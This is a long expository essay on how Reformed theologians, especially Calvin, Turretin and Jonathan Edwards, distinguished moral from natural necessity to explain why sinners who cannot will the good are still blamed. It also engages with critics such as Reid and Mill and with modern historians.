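# Moral and Natural Necessity in Reformed Accounts of Sin

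## Why sinners who cannot will the good are still blamed

Reformed theologians used the terms moral necessity and natural necessity to explain how a person can be unable to do right and still deserve blame for doing wrong. The Reformed churches are the branch of Protestantism that grew out of the Swiss Reformation of the sixteenth century. "Calvinist" is a near synonym for "Reformed" because these churches took so much of their theology from John Calvin (1509–1564), a French reformer who worked in Geneva. They teach that the fall, Adam and Eve's disobedience in Genesis, corrupted human nature so deeply that nobody since has been able to turn to God unless God first changes that person's heart. They also teach that God is still just in punishing people who do not turn.

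Sam Storms' *Are Genuine Freedom and Necessity Incompatible?* (2013) illustrates the difference between natural and moral inability with a drowning child. Someone who cannot swim is naturally unable to save the child, and nobody blames them. Someone who swims well but does not care about the child is morally unable to save it. This person lacks only the inclination, and we condemn them for lacking it.

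Jonathan Edwards, a Congregational minister in colonial New England, gave the best-known defence of the distinction in *Freedom of the Will* (1754). He argued that a person's choice always follows the prevailing motive, the one with the greatest power to move the will at that moment, and that the person still deserves praise or blame for it.

### Three claims that do not fit together

The problem that Edwards inherited comes from three claims, each of them attractive to a Christian of his time:

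- Fallen people cannot will what God commands.
- Nobody is to blame for what they cannot avoid.
- Sinners are to blame for failing to will what God commands.

These three claims cannot all be true: fallen people cannot will what God commands, they are to blame for failing to will it, and nobody is to blame for what they cannot avoid. If the first and third are true, fallen people cannot avoid this failure and so are not to blame for it, which contradicts the second. Any two of the claims are consistent with each other.

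The principle that people are not to blame for what they cannot avoid is hard to give up because ordinary cases support it so well. The Christian Study Library's *Heidelberg Catechism Lord's Day 4*, a Dutch Reformed exposition, gives the example that none of us can break iron with our hands, and that demanding it of us would be unjust. The exposition defends the Reformed doctrine and states this objection before answering it.

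Reformed congregations learned the objection along with the doctrine. *The Heidelberg Catechism*, traditionally attributed to Zacharias Ursinus and Caspar Olevianus, is a 1563 manual of questions and answers for weekly teaching, and the Reformed Church in America still keeps it among its doctrinal standards. In Question 8, the pupil confesses that people are wholly unable to do any good unless they are reborn by the Spirit of God. Question 9 is whether God does people an injustice by requiring what they cannot do. The pupil is to answer no, because God created human beings able to keep the law, and they robbed themselves and all their descendants of that ability by wilful disobedience. This is a good reason to blame those who threw the ability away, but less obviously a good reason to blame descendants who inherited the loss.

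### What fallen people are unable to do

The inability is narrower than it sounds, since Calvinists thought unconverted people could still keep promises and look after their neighbours. In Book 2 of his *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, Calvin asks whether the doctrine puts Camillus, a Roman statesman with a reputation for honour, on a level with the conspirator Catiline. He allows that Camillus had admirable qualities and calls them gifts of God, but he denies that they amount to righteousness, since "the principal part of rectitude is wanting" in anyone who has no zeal for the glory of God. Calvin also thought that shame keeps some people from sinning as badly as they might, and that fear of the law restrains others.

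Fallen people cannot act from the right love. The catechism summarises the law in Christ's words: love God with all your heart, and your neighbour as yourself. A person can do many outwardly decent things without loving in this way. The argument about blame therefore became an argument about inclination and motive. What God commands largely concerns what a person wants, and someone who lacks that desire cannot supply it by effort in the way they might make up for weak arms.

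### Which claim each party gives up

Pelagius, a British monk of the early fifth century, held that fallen people can will what God commands. Calvin reports the dilemma Pelagius posed to Augustine, the North African bishop whose account of sin the Reformed adopted: if sin is necessary, it is not sin, and if it is voluntary, people can avoid it.

The Arminians also questioned human inability, though they conceded far more of it than Pelagius had. They were named after Jacob Arminius, a professor at Leiden who disputed parts of Calvin's teaching. After his death his followers, the Remonstrants, set out their position in *The Five Arminian Articles* (1610). In the third article they agree that a fallen person, "of and by himself", can neither think, will nor do anything truly good. The editorial introduction to the Modern History Sourcebook's *The Canons of the Synod of Dordt* lists "partial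 depravity" among Arminian teachings, but that describes this article poorly, whatever later Arminians may have written.

The Remonstrants disagree with the Reformed in their fourth article, on grace, meaning God's undeserved help. They hold that all good begins and ends with grace, but that people can resist it. If God gives everyone enough grace to believe, and everyone can refuse it, then those who refuse could have accepted it, so blaming them for their unbelief breaks no principle. The five articles do not quite assert that such grace reaches everyone. However, the church historian Philip Schaff, in an account reproduced by the Christian Classics Ethereal Library (CCEL), says the Remonstrants rejected the view that God withholds sufficient grace from those he has not chosen.

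John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, later built on the same idea. In *On Working Out Our Own Salvation* (1785), he traces salvation to "preventing" grace, an old term for grace that comes before anything a person does. This grace includes the first wish to please God. Wesley therefore rejects the excuse that people disobey because they can do nothing, since it ignores this grace.

Reformed theologians held that sinners cannot will the good and are still to blame. The Synod of Dordrecht (1618–19), which included delegates from eight foreign countries, condemned the Arminian position. According to its canons, people without the Spirit's renewing grace are "neither willing nor able to return to God", and God gives that grace only to those he has chosen. The delegates still blamed those who refuse the gospel for their refusal. This conflicts with the principle that nobody is to blame for what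 they cannot avoid, so the Reformed had either to reject that principle or to restrict it. Calvin rejects it, at least where sin is concerned, because he denies that necessity makes sin any less imputable. Edwards restricts it to natural inability, so moral inability is no excuse.

No party to this quarrel proposed that sinners might not be to blame after all. That option belongs to modern sceptics about moral responsibility.

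### Compatibilism and libertarianism

Philosophers now describe the underlying disagreement without mentioning sin. Determinism is the thesis that some prior cause or condition determines every event, and theological determinism adds that God determines them. Compatibilism is the view that a person can be free and responsible even if every choice is determined. Libertarianism about free will is the view that responsibility requires undetermined choices, so that the person could have chosen otherwise in exactly the same circumstances.

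Johnson, in *Christological Arguments for Compatibilism in Reformed Theology*, counts Calvin and Edwards as compatibilists, along with Francis Turretin (1623–1687), who distinguished the kinds of necessity that destroy freedom from those that do not. Calvin's doctrine of providence makes him a determinist, since it holds that God governs everything that happens, including human decisions. Bondage to sin alone would not be enough to make him a compatibilist, because a person who can will only evil might still have several evils to choose between, with nothing determining the choice in advance.

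"Arminian" and "libertarian" have different meanings. The articles of 1610 are about grace and salvation, and contain no general theory of choice. Edwards made a theory of the will the centre of the dispute. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he understood the Arminians to hold that the will acts contingently and without a cause. He applied the name to opponents who thought that a blameworthy will must determine itself and be free from necessity. "Arminian" usually has this sense in discussions of his book.

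### Calvin on necessity and compulsion

Calvin had set out the main Reformed reply two centuries before Edwards. He knew that people found it harsh to say that necessity drags the will into evil, and he thought they were confusing necessity with compulsion. An act is necessary, in his sense, if the person cannot do otherwise. Compulsion, which older writers also call "coaction", means being forced to act against one's will. All compulsion involves necessity of a kind, but Calvin holds that an act can be necessary without being compelled.

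Calvin's proof is a pair of examples, God and the devil. God is good as necessarily as he is God. Calvin thinks anyone can see that God's inability to do evil comes from his boundless goodness and not from outside force, so a scoffer would be wrong to say that God deserves little praise for being good. The devil, since his fall, can do nothing but evil, yet he does it voluntarily. Calvin argues that if necessity removes neither God's freedom in doing good nor the devil's willingness in doing evil, it does not make human sin any less voluntary. The fallen person sins "by a most forward bias of the mind", and by the movement of his own passion. Calvin concludes in the following chapter that man "sins of necessity, yet sins no less voluntarily".

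Calvin did not regard this distinction as new. He quotes Augustine as saying that man became a sinner through liberty, and that the corruption that followed as a penalty turned that liberty into necessity. From Bernard of Clairvaux, a twelfth-century abbot, he takes the paradox that the soul is a slave in respect of necessity and free in respect of will. He accuses Peter Lombard, author of the standard theological textbook of the Middle Ages, of missing the distinction and so giving occasion to a "pernicious error".

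The examples make a good case that a person can act willingly without being able to act otherwise. Calvin also needs the premise that acting willingly is enough for blame, and he supplies it when he answers the objection that punishment is absurd without free choice. It makes no difference, he says, whether someone sins with a free or an enslaved judgment, so long as they sin voluntarily. He escapes Pelagius's dilemma in the same way. In his view, the inference from "voluntary" to "avoidable" fails because it treats what is voluntary as if it were free. Calvin is thus content to describe the fallen will as deprived of liberty. He is plainly a compatibilist about responsibility, but it is less clear that he would call the sinner free.

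A critic can accept everything Calvin says about willingness and still deny that it is enough for blame. When someone pleads that they could not have done otherwise, Calvin also gives a separate defence, the catechism's answer that the inability comes from Adam's voluntary revolt and that all people justly share the guilt of it. But how the will came to be corrupt should matter only if willing the evil is not enough for blame. In that case the devil is a less helpful example, because he brought his condition on himself and Adam's descendants were born into theirs.

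Calvin approves of Augustine's saying that God, in rewarding the righteous, crowns his own gifts and not their merits. God gets the credit for a believer's good will because he is its source, even though the believer acts willingly. Calvin's remark about willingness does not explain why the source of a bad will should not affect blame in the same way.

Calvin's opponents also argued that God would be mocking us if he commanded what is beyond our power. Calvin replies that they misunderstand the purpose of the law, which God set far above human strength to convince us of our weakness and send us to him for help. If Calvin is right, a command is no evidence that the person who receives it can obey. But this does not explain why disobedience should be punishable, and for that Calvin has to rely on the sinner's willingness to sin and on Adam's fall.

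The delegates at Dordrecht also applied the distinction to conversion. They wrote that grace does not act on people as if they were blocks and stones, or force a reluctant will. God changes what the person wants, and the person then obeys willingly. A Calvinist can therefore say that conversion is certain when God acts and still deny that God compels anyone.

Storms, quoting Calvin's passage about God, inserts "natural necessity" in brackets after the phrase about violent force and "moral necessity" after the one about boundless goodness. The insertions show how close Calvin is to Edwards, but the two distinctions are not quite the same. Compulsion makes people act against their will. The non-swimmer on the riverbank is not compelled, but wants to save the child and lacks the skill. Calvin's contrast between necessity and compulsion does not obviously cover this case, whereas Edwards's natural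 inability includes any defect of mind or body, and any outside obstacle, that stops people from doing what they want to do.

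## Turretin on which kinds of necessity destroy freedom

Calvin used a single distinction, between necessity and compulsion. A century later Francis Turretin, a professor of theology in Geneva, faced opponents, including Jesuits and Remonstrants, who argued that a will under any necessity is not free. Turretin answered them in the *Institutes of Elenctic Theology* (1679–1685), a handbook of controversy ("elenctic" means "refuting"). He sorted necessity into six kinds and argued that only two of them destroy freedom.

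### The two marks of a free act

Turretin had to define freedom before he could sort the kinds of necessity. *Francis Turretin On Human Free Choice* (Kim, 2017) follows his argument through the opening questions of the tenth topic. Turretin admits that the term "free choice" does not appear in the Bible. He thinks the Greek fathers took it from the Platonists, and he warns that it can suggest a power of self-determination that belongs to God alone. He keeps the term for the more modest power by which a rational soul does what it pleases after a judgment of reason.

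In a free act, according to Turretin, the person judges that the act is worth doing, which he calls "choice", and then does it willingly. He assigns the judgment to the intellect and the willingness to the will. But he also writes that one faculty of the soul both judges what is good and embraces it, so he does not treat the intellect and will as separate agents. Such an act has what he calls rational spontaneity, or "rational willingness" in some translations.

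This gives Turretin a simple test. A necessity destroys freedom if it takes away either the judgment or the willingness.

### Six kinds of necessity

Coaction takes away the willingness. It comes from an outside agent, as when someone stronger drags a man from his house. Barthold Holtzfuz, a German Reformed professor, explains in his 1707 *Theological Dissertation on the Free Will of Man* (machine-translated into English in 2026) that outside force can affect acts the will performs through another power, such as walking or writing. For example, an attacker can push a victim's hand across a page.

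Turretin holds that physical necessity destroys freedom because it takes away judgment. Things under this necessity act by a blind impulse of nature, as when fire burns dry wood or a thirsty horse drinks. Holtzfuz says that animals share the freedom from coaction, or outside force, because they go to food and drink of their own accord. For Turretin, a horse that drinks willingly is still not free, because it drinks from instinct, without judging whether to drink.

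Turretin holds that the necessity of dependence on God leaves both marks of freedom intact. Every creature depends on God to exist and to act, so a woman writing a letter could not move the pen unless God sustained and moved her. According to Turretin, God moves each thing according to its own nature, and therefore moves a rational creature through its own judging and willing. A Remonstrant would hesitate to agree that this preserves the woman's freedom, because in Turretin's account God determines what she does as well as keeping her able to do it.

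Turretin also considers the necessity of the event. If God knows that Peter will deny Christ, Peter will certainly deny him. Turretin replies with a medieval distinction between the necessity of the consequence and the necessity of the consequent. The necessity of the consequence applies to the whole conditional, so it is necessary that if God knows Peter will deny Christ, Peter will do it. The necessity of the consequent would apply to the denial itself, so that Peter could not avoid denying Christ. In symbols, □(K → D) does not entail K → □D, where K is God's knowledge and D is the denial.

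The logic is sound, but it does not answer the Arminian complaint. Den Boer points out in *Perspectief op vruchtbare samenwerking* that Arminius accepted the distinction too. Arminius could agree that God was free not to reject anyone, so that nobody's damnation is absolutely necessary. But once God has decided to withhold the grace that certain people need in order to believe, their unbelief and damnation follow. Den Boer thinks the Reformed have yet to answer this objection.

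Under rational necessity, the will follows the last judgment of the practical intellect, which is a person's final verdict on what to do here and now. Turretin's example is Adam. His will went against his absolute judgment that he must not eat the fruit and followed his last judgment, a comparative one, that the fruit was good for food. Turretin explains in the same way how someone who knows the gospel to be true can deny it. He sees no loss of willingness in this necessity, because the verdict is the person's own and everyone naturally seeks what they take to be good. The doctrine is hard to test, however, because one can always treat what a person did as proof of what they last judged best.

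The sixth kind, which Turretin calls "moral", comes from good or bad habits, meaning settled dispositions. This is why the saints in heaven cannot sin and fallen people cannot avoid sinning. Such a habit shapes what a person finds attractive, so the person still uses judgment and acts willingly. Edwards later used "moral necessity" more broadly, for the sure connection between any choice and the inclinations or motives behind it, so his term also covers much of what Turretin called rational necessity.

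The non-swimmer on the riverbank does not fit any of Turretin's six kinds of necessity very well. He judges that he should save the child and wants to, so his willing has both marks of freedom, but his body cannot carry it out. Turretin's list sorts the ways an act can be necessary, but a theory of excuses must also cover people who cannot act at all.

### Why Turretin rejects indifference

Turretin's opponents thought freedom requires more than judgment and willingness. Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, held that when everything required for acting is in place, a free agent can still act, not act, or do something contrary. Turretin calls this "indifference". Kim glosses it as an equilibrium in which the will has no reason to prefer one act to another, but Molina's definition doesn't require that. On Molina's view, a person could have much better reasons for one option and still be able to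 take the other.

Turretin argues that the clearest examples of free agents are not indifferent. God cannot be evil, Christ could not sin, and neither can the angels and saints in heaven. He adds that nobody can help wanting to be happy, though people want nothing more willingly. These examples count against opponents who agreed that God and the saints are free. They don't settle whether beings on trial, whom God will punish if they fail, need a kind of freedom that God and the saints do not.

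Turretin makes a further argument in his account of Adam before the fall, which Heidelblog's *Turretin On The Covenant Of Nature (4)* reprints from the eighth topic. He writes that if the practical intellect did not determine the will, the will would be an irrational appetite, and Adam would have sought evil as evil. Turretin thinks that people who choose evil always do so because it looks useful or pleasant. This is an argument against a will that ignores reasons altogether. It is less effective against Molina, whose free agent may be choosing between two acts that each have reasons in their favor.

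Den Boer also lists four bad consequences that Turretin saw in an indifferent will:

- Prayers and exhortations would be useless.
- God's promise of holiness, and the power of his grace, would come to nothing.
- Believers would lose their comfort, since they could never be sure of grace.
- God would not rule the will, and people would be the authors of their own conversion.

The last three would trouble a Calvinist more than a Jesuit or a Remonstrant, who could accept some of them in a milder form. The first is doubtful even on Turretin's terms, because a preacher can give a congregation good reasons to repent without supposing that those reasons determine what each person will do.

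Turretin does allow the will a limited indifference. He says that before the will operates, "in the first act", it can act or hold back, and can turn to either of two opposites. In what he calls "the second act", when everything required for acting is in place, including God's providence and the intellect's last judgment, he says the will goes only one way.

He pairs this with another scholastic distinction, between the compound and divided senses of a sentence. The stock example is "someone who is sitting can stand". In the compound sense this is false, because nobody can sit and stand at once. In the divided sense it is true, because a seated person has the power to stand. Turretin likewise holds that the will has a power for opposites in the divided sense, although it can carry out only one of them.

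### How an enslaved will sins freely

In the eighth topic, Turretin explains what the fall took away by listing kinds of liberty. Clark reproduces the list in *Turretin On The Covenant Of Nature (3)*. God alone has the liberty of independence, since every creature depends on him. Adam was free from coaction, from physical necessity, and from slavery to sin and misery. Turretin calls the first two of these freedoms "essential" liberty, which human beings have in every state. Freedom from slavery is "accidental", meaning a person can lose it and still have essential liberty.

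According to Turretin, fallen people have lost only the freedom from slavery. He says in the tenth topic that free choice always remains in human beings, yet "no powers to do the good are left". A corrupt disposition makes some sin look useful or pleasant, the person judges that it is the thing to do, and the will follows. No one forces the sinner, who still judges by reason. Turretin therefore concludes that the sinner, who cannot avoid sinning, continues "to sin most freely and with the highest freedom".

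That phrase follows from his definition, although it sounds provocative. A sinner who acts on a settled love of sin does what they please, for reasons that seem good to them. A reluctant sinner would, if anything, be less obviously free. Someone who thinks blame requires the power to do right will reply that Turretin has shown only that sinners act willingly, which Calvin had already said.

Turretin's psychology also creates a difficulty that Calvin's simpler contrast did not. If the will always follows the intellect's last judgment, every sin involves a mistake about what is good here and now, and mistakes often excuse people. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because someone switched the labels is not guilty of poisoning. Turretin's answer must rest on his distinction between kinds of judgment. Adam knew that he must not eat, and the apostate knows that the gospel is true, so neither can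 plead ignorance. This answer works less well for people who have never known better. Turretin helped draft the Helvetic Consensus of 1675, a Swiss statement against the French Reformed theologians of Saumur, in a later dispute about such people's abilities.

### Synchronic contingency

Historians disagree about whether this makes Turretin a compatibilist. Until recently, most writers classed the older Reformed theology as a kind of determinism. *Divine Will and Human Choice* (Muller 2017) describes how Antonie Vos and a group of mainly Dutch scholars challenged that view, above all in *Reformed Thought on Freedom* (2010). They point to Turretin's boast that the Reformed "establish free choice far more truly than our opponents". They also argue that he and other Reformed scholastics relied on what modern scholars call synchronic contingency, an idea from the medieval Franciscan John Duns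 Scotus.

An event is contingent if it could have been otherwise, but accounts differ on when the alternative must be possible. In a review of Paul Helm's *Reforming Free Will*, Schendel (2021) uses the example of sitting down at a patio table. On a diachronic account, sitting at noon is contingent because before noon it was possible to remain standing. On a synchronic account, the power to choose to stand remains at noon, even in the act of choosing to sit.

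Let S mean that a person chooses at noon to sit. Synchronic contingency is the claim that S is true and not-S is possible for that same moment (S ∧ ◇¬S). It is not the claim that S and not-S could be true together, ◇(S ∧ ¬S), which is a contradiction that nobody in the debate accepts. The scholastics marked the difference by affirming a "simultaneity of potencies" and denying a "potency for simultaneity".

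Kim doubts that Turretin held the synchronic view. Scotus made the will self-determining, whereas Turretin says the intellect determines it. Kim also reads Turretin's distinction between the divided and compound senses as Aristotle's older one, in which the seated person can stand at another time. This is a fair reading of the sitting example, but it does not prove that Turretin understood the will's own powers the same way. A power that remains when unused could be present at the moment of choice without being a Scotist power of self-determination.

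### Helm and Muller on whether Edwards broke with Turretin

Helm (2018), in *Francis Turretin and Jonathan Edwards on Compatibilism*, holds that the two theologians agreed. Turretin located freedom in rational spontaneity rather than indifference. Helm thinks Edwards respected the distinctions Muller uses to separate him from Turretin, between choosing among contrary options and choosing none. Both theologians also taught that God, Christ in his human nature and the redeemed in heaven do not act from indifference.

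Schendel reports that Helm, in his later book, asks what an unused power explains. Someone who chooses to sit has exercised one power, which is then "spent". Their unused power to choose standing now lies in the past, so nobody can realise it, and it does not explain why they sat. Helm also asks how God could infallibly know a choice if, even given God's will, the person might choose the opposite. Helm himself holds that every choice has a full set of causes and could have gone differently only if some of those causes had been different.

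Schendel replies that the issue is whether the person had the other power at the moment of choosing, not whether they can now undo the choice. This corrects Helm on timing, but it does not settle whether the person could have used that power with the same last judgment in place, which is where compatibilists and libertarians disagree. On God's knowledge, Schendel answers that God and a human being can both produce the same act because they are causes of different orders.

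Building on this idea, Muller (2022), in *Providence, Freedom, and the Will in Early Modern Reformed Theology*, calls the older Reformed theologians "concurrentist", after God's concurrence, or joint action, with creatures. Most of those he studies held a version in which God moves the will from being able to act to acting, without taking over the will's own causality. Muller thinks that libertarians give up God's determination of choices in order to save human freedom, while compatibilists keep spontaneity but give up real alternatives. He argues that the Reformed scholastics tried to keep both God's determination and real alternatives. They saw the will as a free cause, which by definition is not fixed on one effect.

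In *Jonathan Edwards and Francis Turretin on Necessity, Contingency, and Freedom of Will*, Muller (2014) argues that Edwards abandoned this view. On Muller's reading, Edwards held that things appear contingent only because we don't know their causes, and that external causes or the will's own predispositions determine the will to one effect. Muller traces this position to Hobbes, Locke and eighteenth-century philosophy. He also notes that Edwards lost the older distinction between free will, which concerns spontaneity, and free choice, which concerns deliberating and selecting one object over another. Muller adds that some early readers criticised Edwards for departing from Reformed teaching and others praised him for it. Still others defended him as faithful to that teaching, so his reception does not settle whether he departed from it.

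The alternatives Muller defends are mostly morally neutral, such as the choice between a Belgian abbey ale and a Czech pilsner. He agrees that unregenerate people exercise their wills sinfully until grace restores their nature. Even if he is right about Turretin, a fallen person may be free to choose between drinks, or between sins, without being able to love God. Blame for failing to love God would still need a basis other than the power to love him.

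### What would decide the question

The passages Kim quotes favour Helm on the narrow question. Turretin writes that the will is always determined, by providence from outside and by the intellect from within. He says it is open before the requirements for acting are met. This looks like compatibilism in the ordinary sense. Kim objects that Turretin allows the will to resist earlier judgments of the intellect, but a compatibilist can say that too, since people often act against what they know to be right. Muller himself allows that the concurrentist view treats free choice and God's willing as compatible "in its own way", so part of the disagreement is over the word "compatibilism".

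The remaining disagreement is about what Turretin thought the unused power amounts to. Edwards could agree that a seated person has not lost the ability to stand. To settle the question, we would need a passage where Turretin says whether a person can still choose otherwise at the same instant, given the intellect's last judgment and God's concurrence. His rejection of indifference comes close to denying it. Both sides can cite a passage in the sixth topic, where he writes that a predetermined will can "always be indifferent" in the first act and the divided sense, but denies this in the second act and the compound sense.

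Muller's case is stronger when it concerns the intellect's judgment, which precedes the will's choice. In a passage that Reformed Books Online's *On Free Choice* quotes, he locates the source of alternatives in "the free determinations of the intellect" as well as in the will. If Turretin taught that the intellect could have reached a different last judgment with all the earlier causes unchanged, Helm would be wrong about Turretin. If Turretin taught that those causes determine the judgment, he seems to differ from a compatibilist only in vocabulary.

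Conclusions about Turretin would not apply to all the Reformed. Holtzfuz reported in 1707 that some of them defined free will by rational preference, as Turretin did, while many others kept the definition that Turretin rejected. He listed Franciscus Junius, William Ames and Richard Baxter among those others. Holtzfuz shared their view and may have overstated their number, but his report makes it unlikely that Edwards broke with a single settled Reformed position.

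Daniel Wyttenbach, a Reformed theologian, meant the same thing by moral necessity as Edwards came to mean. In theses published in 1747, seven years before *Freedom of the Will*, he rejected the liberty of indifference, arguing that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. The only necessity he allowed in free choice was a moral one, which he described as the certainty with which motives leave a person "sweetly and willingly inclined" to one thing or another.

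## How Edwards defines moral and natural inability

Edwards begins *Freedom of the Will* with five short sections of definitions. He thought people who argue about free will switch between two senses of words such as "necessary" and "unable" without noticing. His definition of moral inability comes in the fourth section and relies on his earlier discussion of choice, motive and necessity.

### The will and the prevailing motive

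In the opening section, *Concerning the Nature of the Will*, Edwards defines the will as the power by which the mind chooses. An act of will is a choice, and to refuse something is to choose its absence. He also equates choosing with preferring. The English philosopher John Locke had doubted this, because a man may prefer flying to walking although nobody would say he wills to fly. Edwards replies that we immediately will some exertion of our own bodies, such as moving our legs. The man does not prefer to flap his arms, since he expects nothing to come of it.

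Locke also thought that will and desire can conflict. Suppose someone I cannot refuse makes me argue his case to a third person, and I hope to fail. Edwards answers that the will and the desire here have different objects. I will to say the words and, all things considered, want to say them, but I neither want nor will that they succeed. If Edwards is right, nobody ever chooses an act while preferring, on the whole, not to do it.

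The next section, *Concerning the Determination of the Will*, is about what makes a person choose one thing rather than another. Edwards's answer is the "strongest motive", or prevailing motive. By a motive he means everything that moves the mind towards a choice, so a thief's debts, his envy and the open window may together make up one motive. The person must have the motive in view, because something they have not perceived or thought of cannot attract them. A motive's strength is its tendency to move the will, and Edwards says the motive has this tendency before the choice takes place.

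Edwards gives a partial list of what makes an option attractive, including how pleasant it looks in itself, how much pleasure or trouble will come with it, and how soon. People also prefer a likely pleasure to an unlikely one, and one they imagine vividly to one they imagine faintly. Their temperament, education and present mood affect all of this. Edwards says that the overall attraction is somehow compounded of the good a person expects, its apparent probability and the liveliness of the idea. The attraction rises with each of the three, but he offers no formula for combining them. Thomason (2012), in *Jonathan Edwards on the Freedom and the Will*, compares the process to the rule in Newtonian physics for combining several forces into one. He thinks Edwards pictured a simple mechanism rather than a person doing a calculation.

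Edwards's example is a drunkard with his liquor in front of him. The man may judge that tomorrow's misery will be worse than going without a drink now. But his immediate choice is between drinking and leaving the glass alone, and if he drinks, drinking is what most attracts him at that moment. Edwards says that the will always is as "the greatest apparent good" is, but by "good" he means only "agreeable", not morally good or best for the person in the long run.

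Edwards avoids Turretin's difficulty that every sin seems to involve a mistake about what is good. He says that the will follows the last dictate of the understanding only if "understanding" includes everything the mind perceives. The judgment of reason is one influence on the will, and other attractions can outweigh it. The drunkard in his example may be right about all the consequences and still drink, so he cannot excuse himself by claiming he was mistaken.

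### Whether the strongest motive is only the one that wins

If we can identify the strongest motive only by seeing what the person chose, then "the strongest motive determines the will" means only that the will follows whichever motive it follows. Edwards comes close to conceding this when he writes that a thing's appearing most agreeable to the mind and the mind's preferring it "seem scarcely distinct". For that reason he prefers to say that the will *is as* the greatest apparent good, rather than that this good determines the will. In his account, whatever makes the object appear so agreeable is what *determines* the will.

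Edwards is therefore making two claims. The first, that people choose what most attracts them, is nearly true by definition. He defends it by saying that it would be a contradiction for people to do as they please and yet not do what is agreeable to them. The second is the causal claim that facts about the object and the person's mind determine in advance which option will attract them most. Moral necessity depends on this causal claim, which the argument about doing as we please does not support.

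The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the classic statement of the objection in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788). He complained that nobody who relied on the maxim had tried to explain "strongest", which is unfair to Edwards, who had tried 34 years earlier. But Reid also argued that no independent measure of strength makes the maxim true. If we measure a motive by the effort it takes to resist it, a person who does their duty against a violent appetite acts on the weaker motive. If we measure it by what reason judges best, everyone who gives in to temptation acts on the weaker motive.

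Edwards could accept both results. He identified strength with the combined pull of everything the person has in view, not with the force of a passion or the verdict of reason. The person who resists the appetite may also be thinking of a promise, or of how they will feel tomorrow. This reply is consistent, but it makes the measurement problem worse because no one can observe the combined pull directly.

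John Stuart Mill, the English utilitarian, tried to do better in 1865, in a passage that The Spectator's *Mr. J. S. Mill on Free-Will and Necessity* quotes in full. He first proposed measuring motives by the pleasure or pain a person expects. The reviewer objected that fierce and gloomy fanatics have had some of the most powerful motives in history, and that we know far less about the pleasure an act will bring than about the force of the impulse.

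Mill's other answer was an analogy with scales. Even if "the heavier weight" meant only the one that lifts the other, we would still learn something from being told that one of them is always the heavier. Likewise, if everything else is the same, the motive that prevails today will prevail tomorrow. The reviewer replied that we can tell which weight is heavier by picking them up. He added that if a motive wins one day and loses the next, Mill will say that it must have weakened in the meantime.

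The best reply for Edwards combines Mill's scales with Edwards's own list of what makes an option attractive. A drunkard's friends can put the bottle out of sight, delay the drink or make the penalty for drinking more certain, and they can predict before he chooses that each change will make him less likely to drink. If the predictions succeed, they give evidence about the strength of his motives that does not depend on waiting to see which one he acts on, so the causal claim is more than a truism.

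But such evidence would not show that the claim is true without exception. Reid agrees that we can often predict people's actions from their motives, but he says the same would be true of free people, since they usually choose what pleases them or serves their interests. He compares motives to lawyers before a judge. A win does not prove that the winning lawyer was more powerful, because the judge made the decision. Edwards needs a connection that never fails, and nobody can test for one by putting a person back into exactly the same state of mind. He must therefore rely on the principle that nothing happens without a cause, which he defends in Part II.

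Reid also gave an example in which no motive seems strongest. A man who owes a shilling and has two hundred equally good ones pays with one of them without any trouble. Edwards had discussed a similar case, in which a man decides to touch a square on a chessboard. According to Thomason, Edwards's man first decides to touch some square, then decides to let accident settle which, and finally touches the one his eye happens to be on. Thomason points out that this leads to a regress if the man must also prefer one accident to another. The regress stops if attention picks out a square without any choice. These cases matter little for blame, however, because Reid agrees that an act done without a motive deserves neither praise nor blame.

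### What "necessary" means

In *Concerning the meaning of the terms, Necessity, Impossibility, Inability, &c*, Edwards says that in ordinary speech we call something necessary when it will happen whatever we do to oppose it. For example, a prisoner must stay in his cell because the door will hold however hard he pushes. "Impossible", "irresistible" and "unable" likewise suggest that someone tries, or might try, and fails.

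Philosophers use "necessary" without that suggestion. They say that God existed necessarily before the creation, when there was nobody to oppose him. Edwards defines this philosophical necessity as a "full and fixed connection" between the subject and the predicate of a proposition. He means that the thing is certain in itself, whether or not anyone knows about it. He lists three ways in which this can come about:

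- Denying the thing would be a contradiction or a gross absurdity, as with two and two making four.
- The thing exists already or has already happened, so it is too late for it not to have happened.
- The thing follows surely from something else that is fixed in either of these ways. Edwards calls this "necessity of consequence".

A future choice can be necessary only by following from something else, because it has not happened yet and could fail to happen without contradiction.

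Turretin's "necessity of the consequence" was weaker than the necessity Edwards describes, because it made only the conditional necessary. Edwards adds the premise that the motives already exist and so are fixed. Let M be a person's motives and state of mind, V the choice that follows, and □ "it is now fixed that". Then □(M → V) and □M validly imply □V. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say, as Molina did, that the same motives could have led to a different choice.

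Edwards warns that readers will find it hard to keep to the philosophical sense of "necessary", because we learn its ordinary sense as children and it comes back whenever we hear the word. A reader who agrees that a choice was "necessary" may soon imagine the person struggling against it in vain.

### Moral and natural necessity

The phrase "moral necessity" already had several uses. In *Of the distinction of natural and moral Necessity, and Inability*, Edwards mentions these and sets them aside:

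- Duty, as when someone must keep a promise.
- Strong self-interest, as when a merchant must sell or be ruined. (People often call this simply "necessity".)
- High probability, good enough to act on in everyday life but short of certainty.

Edwards uses "moral necessity" for the sure connection between "moral causes", such as inclinations, habits and motives, and the choices and actions they produce. Jonathan Bennett explains in an editorial note to his modernised version of Edwards that "moral" here has an old sense close to "psychological", so a craving for gin is as much a moral cause as a love of justice.

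Natural necessity comes from any cause other than moral causes such as inclination. People feel pain when something wounds them, and they fall when nothing supports them. Edwards also includes the way we assent to "two and two make four" as soon as we understand it. This assent is a mental act but does not come from inclination, so his distinction between natural and moral necessity is not a division between body and mind.

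Edwards then argues that moral necessity can be as absolute as natural necessity. Everybody agrees that a strong motive is hard to resist, and a stronger one harder. A man with twenty degrees of strength can overcome ten degrees of difficulty but not thirty. No human has infinite strength, so a strong enough motive would be impossible to resist, and the choice would follow as surely as a dropped stone falls.

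This argument assumes that the difficulty can always increase until it exceeds the strength. An Arminian could reply that God gives people enough strength for every temptation they meet. The argument also proves only that some choices are morally necessary, as Edwards acknowledges when he leaves open here whether the strongest motive always determines the will. That would be enough for the Reformed doctrine of sin, which is about one overwhelming disposition, but not for his general theory of choice.

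Edwards's talk of strength and difficulty also fits awkwardly with his own account of the will. It suggests a person using willpower against their motives, whereas he holds that nobody's present will can oppose itself. He is probably adopting his opponents' view to argue with them, since he speaks of whatever power people "may be supposed to have".

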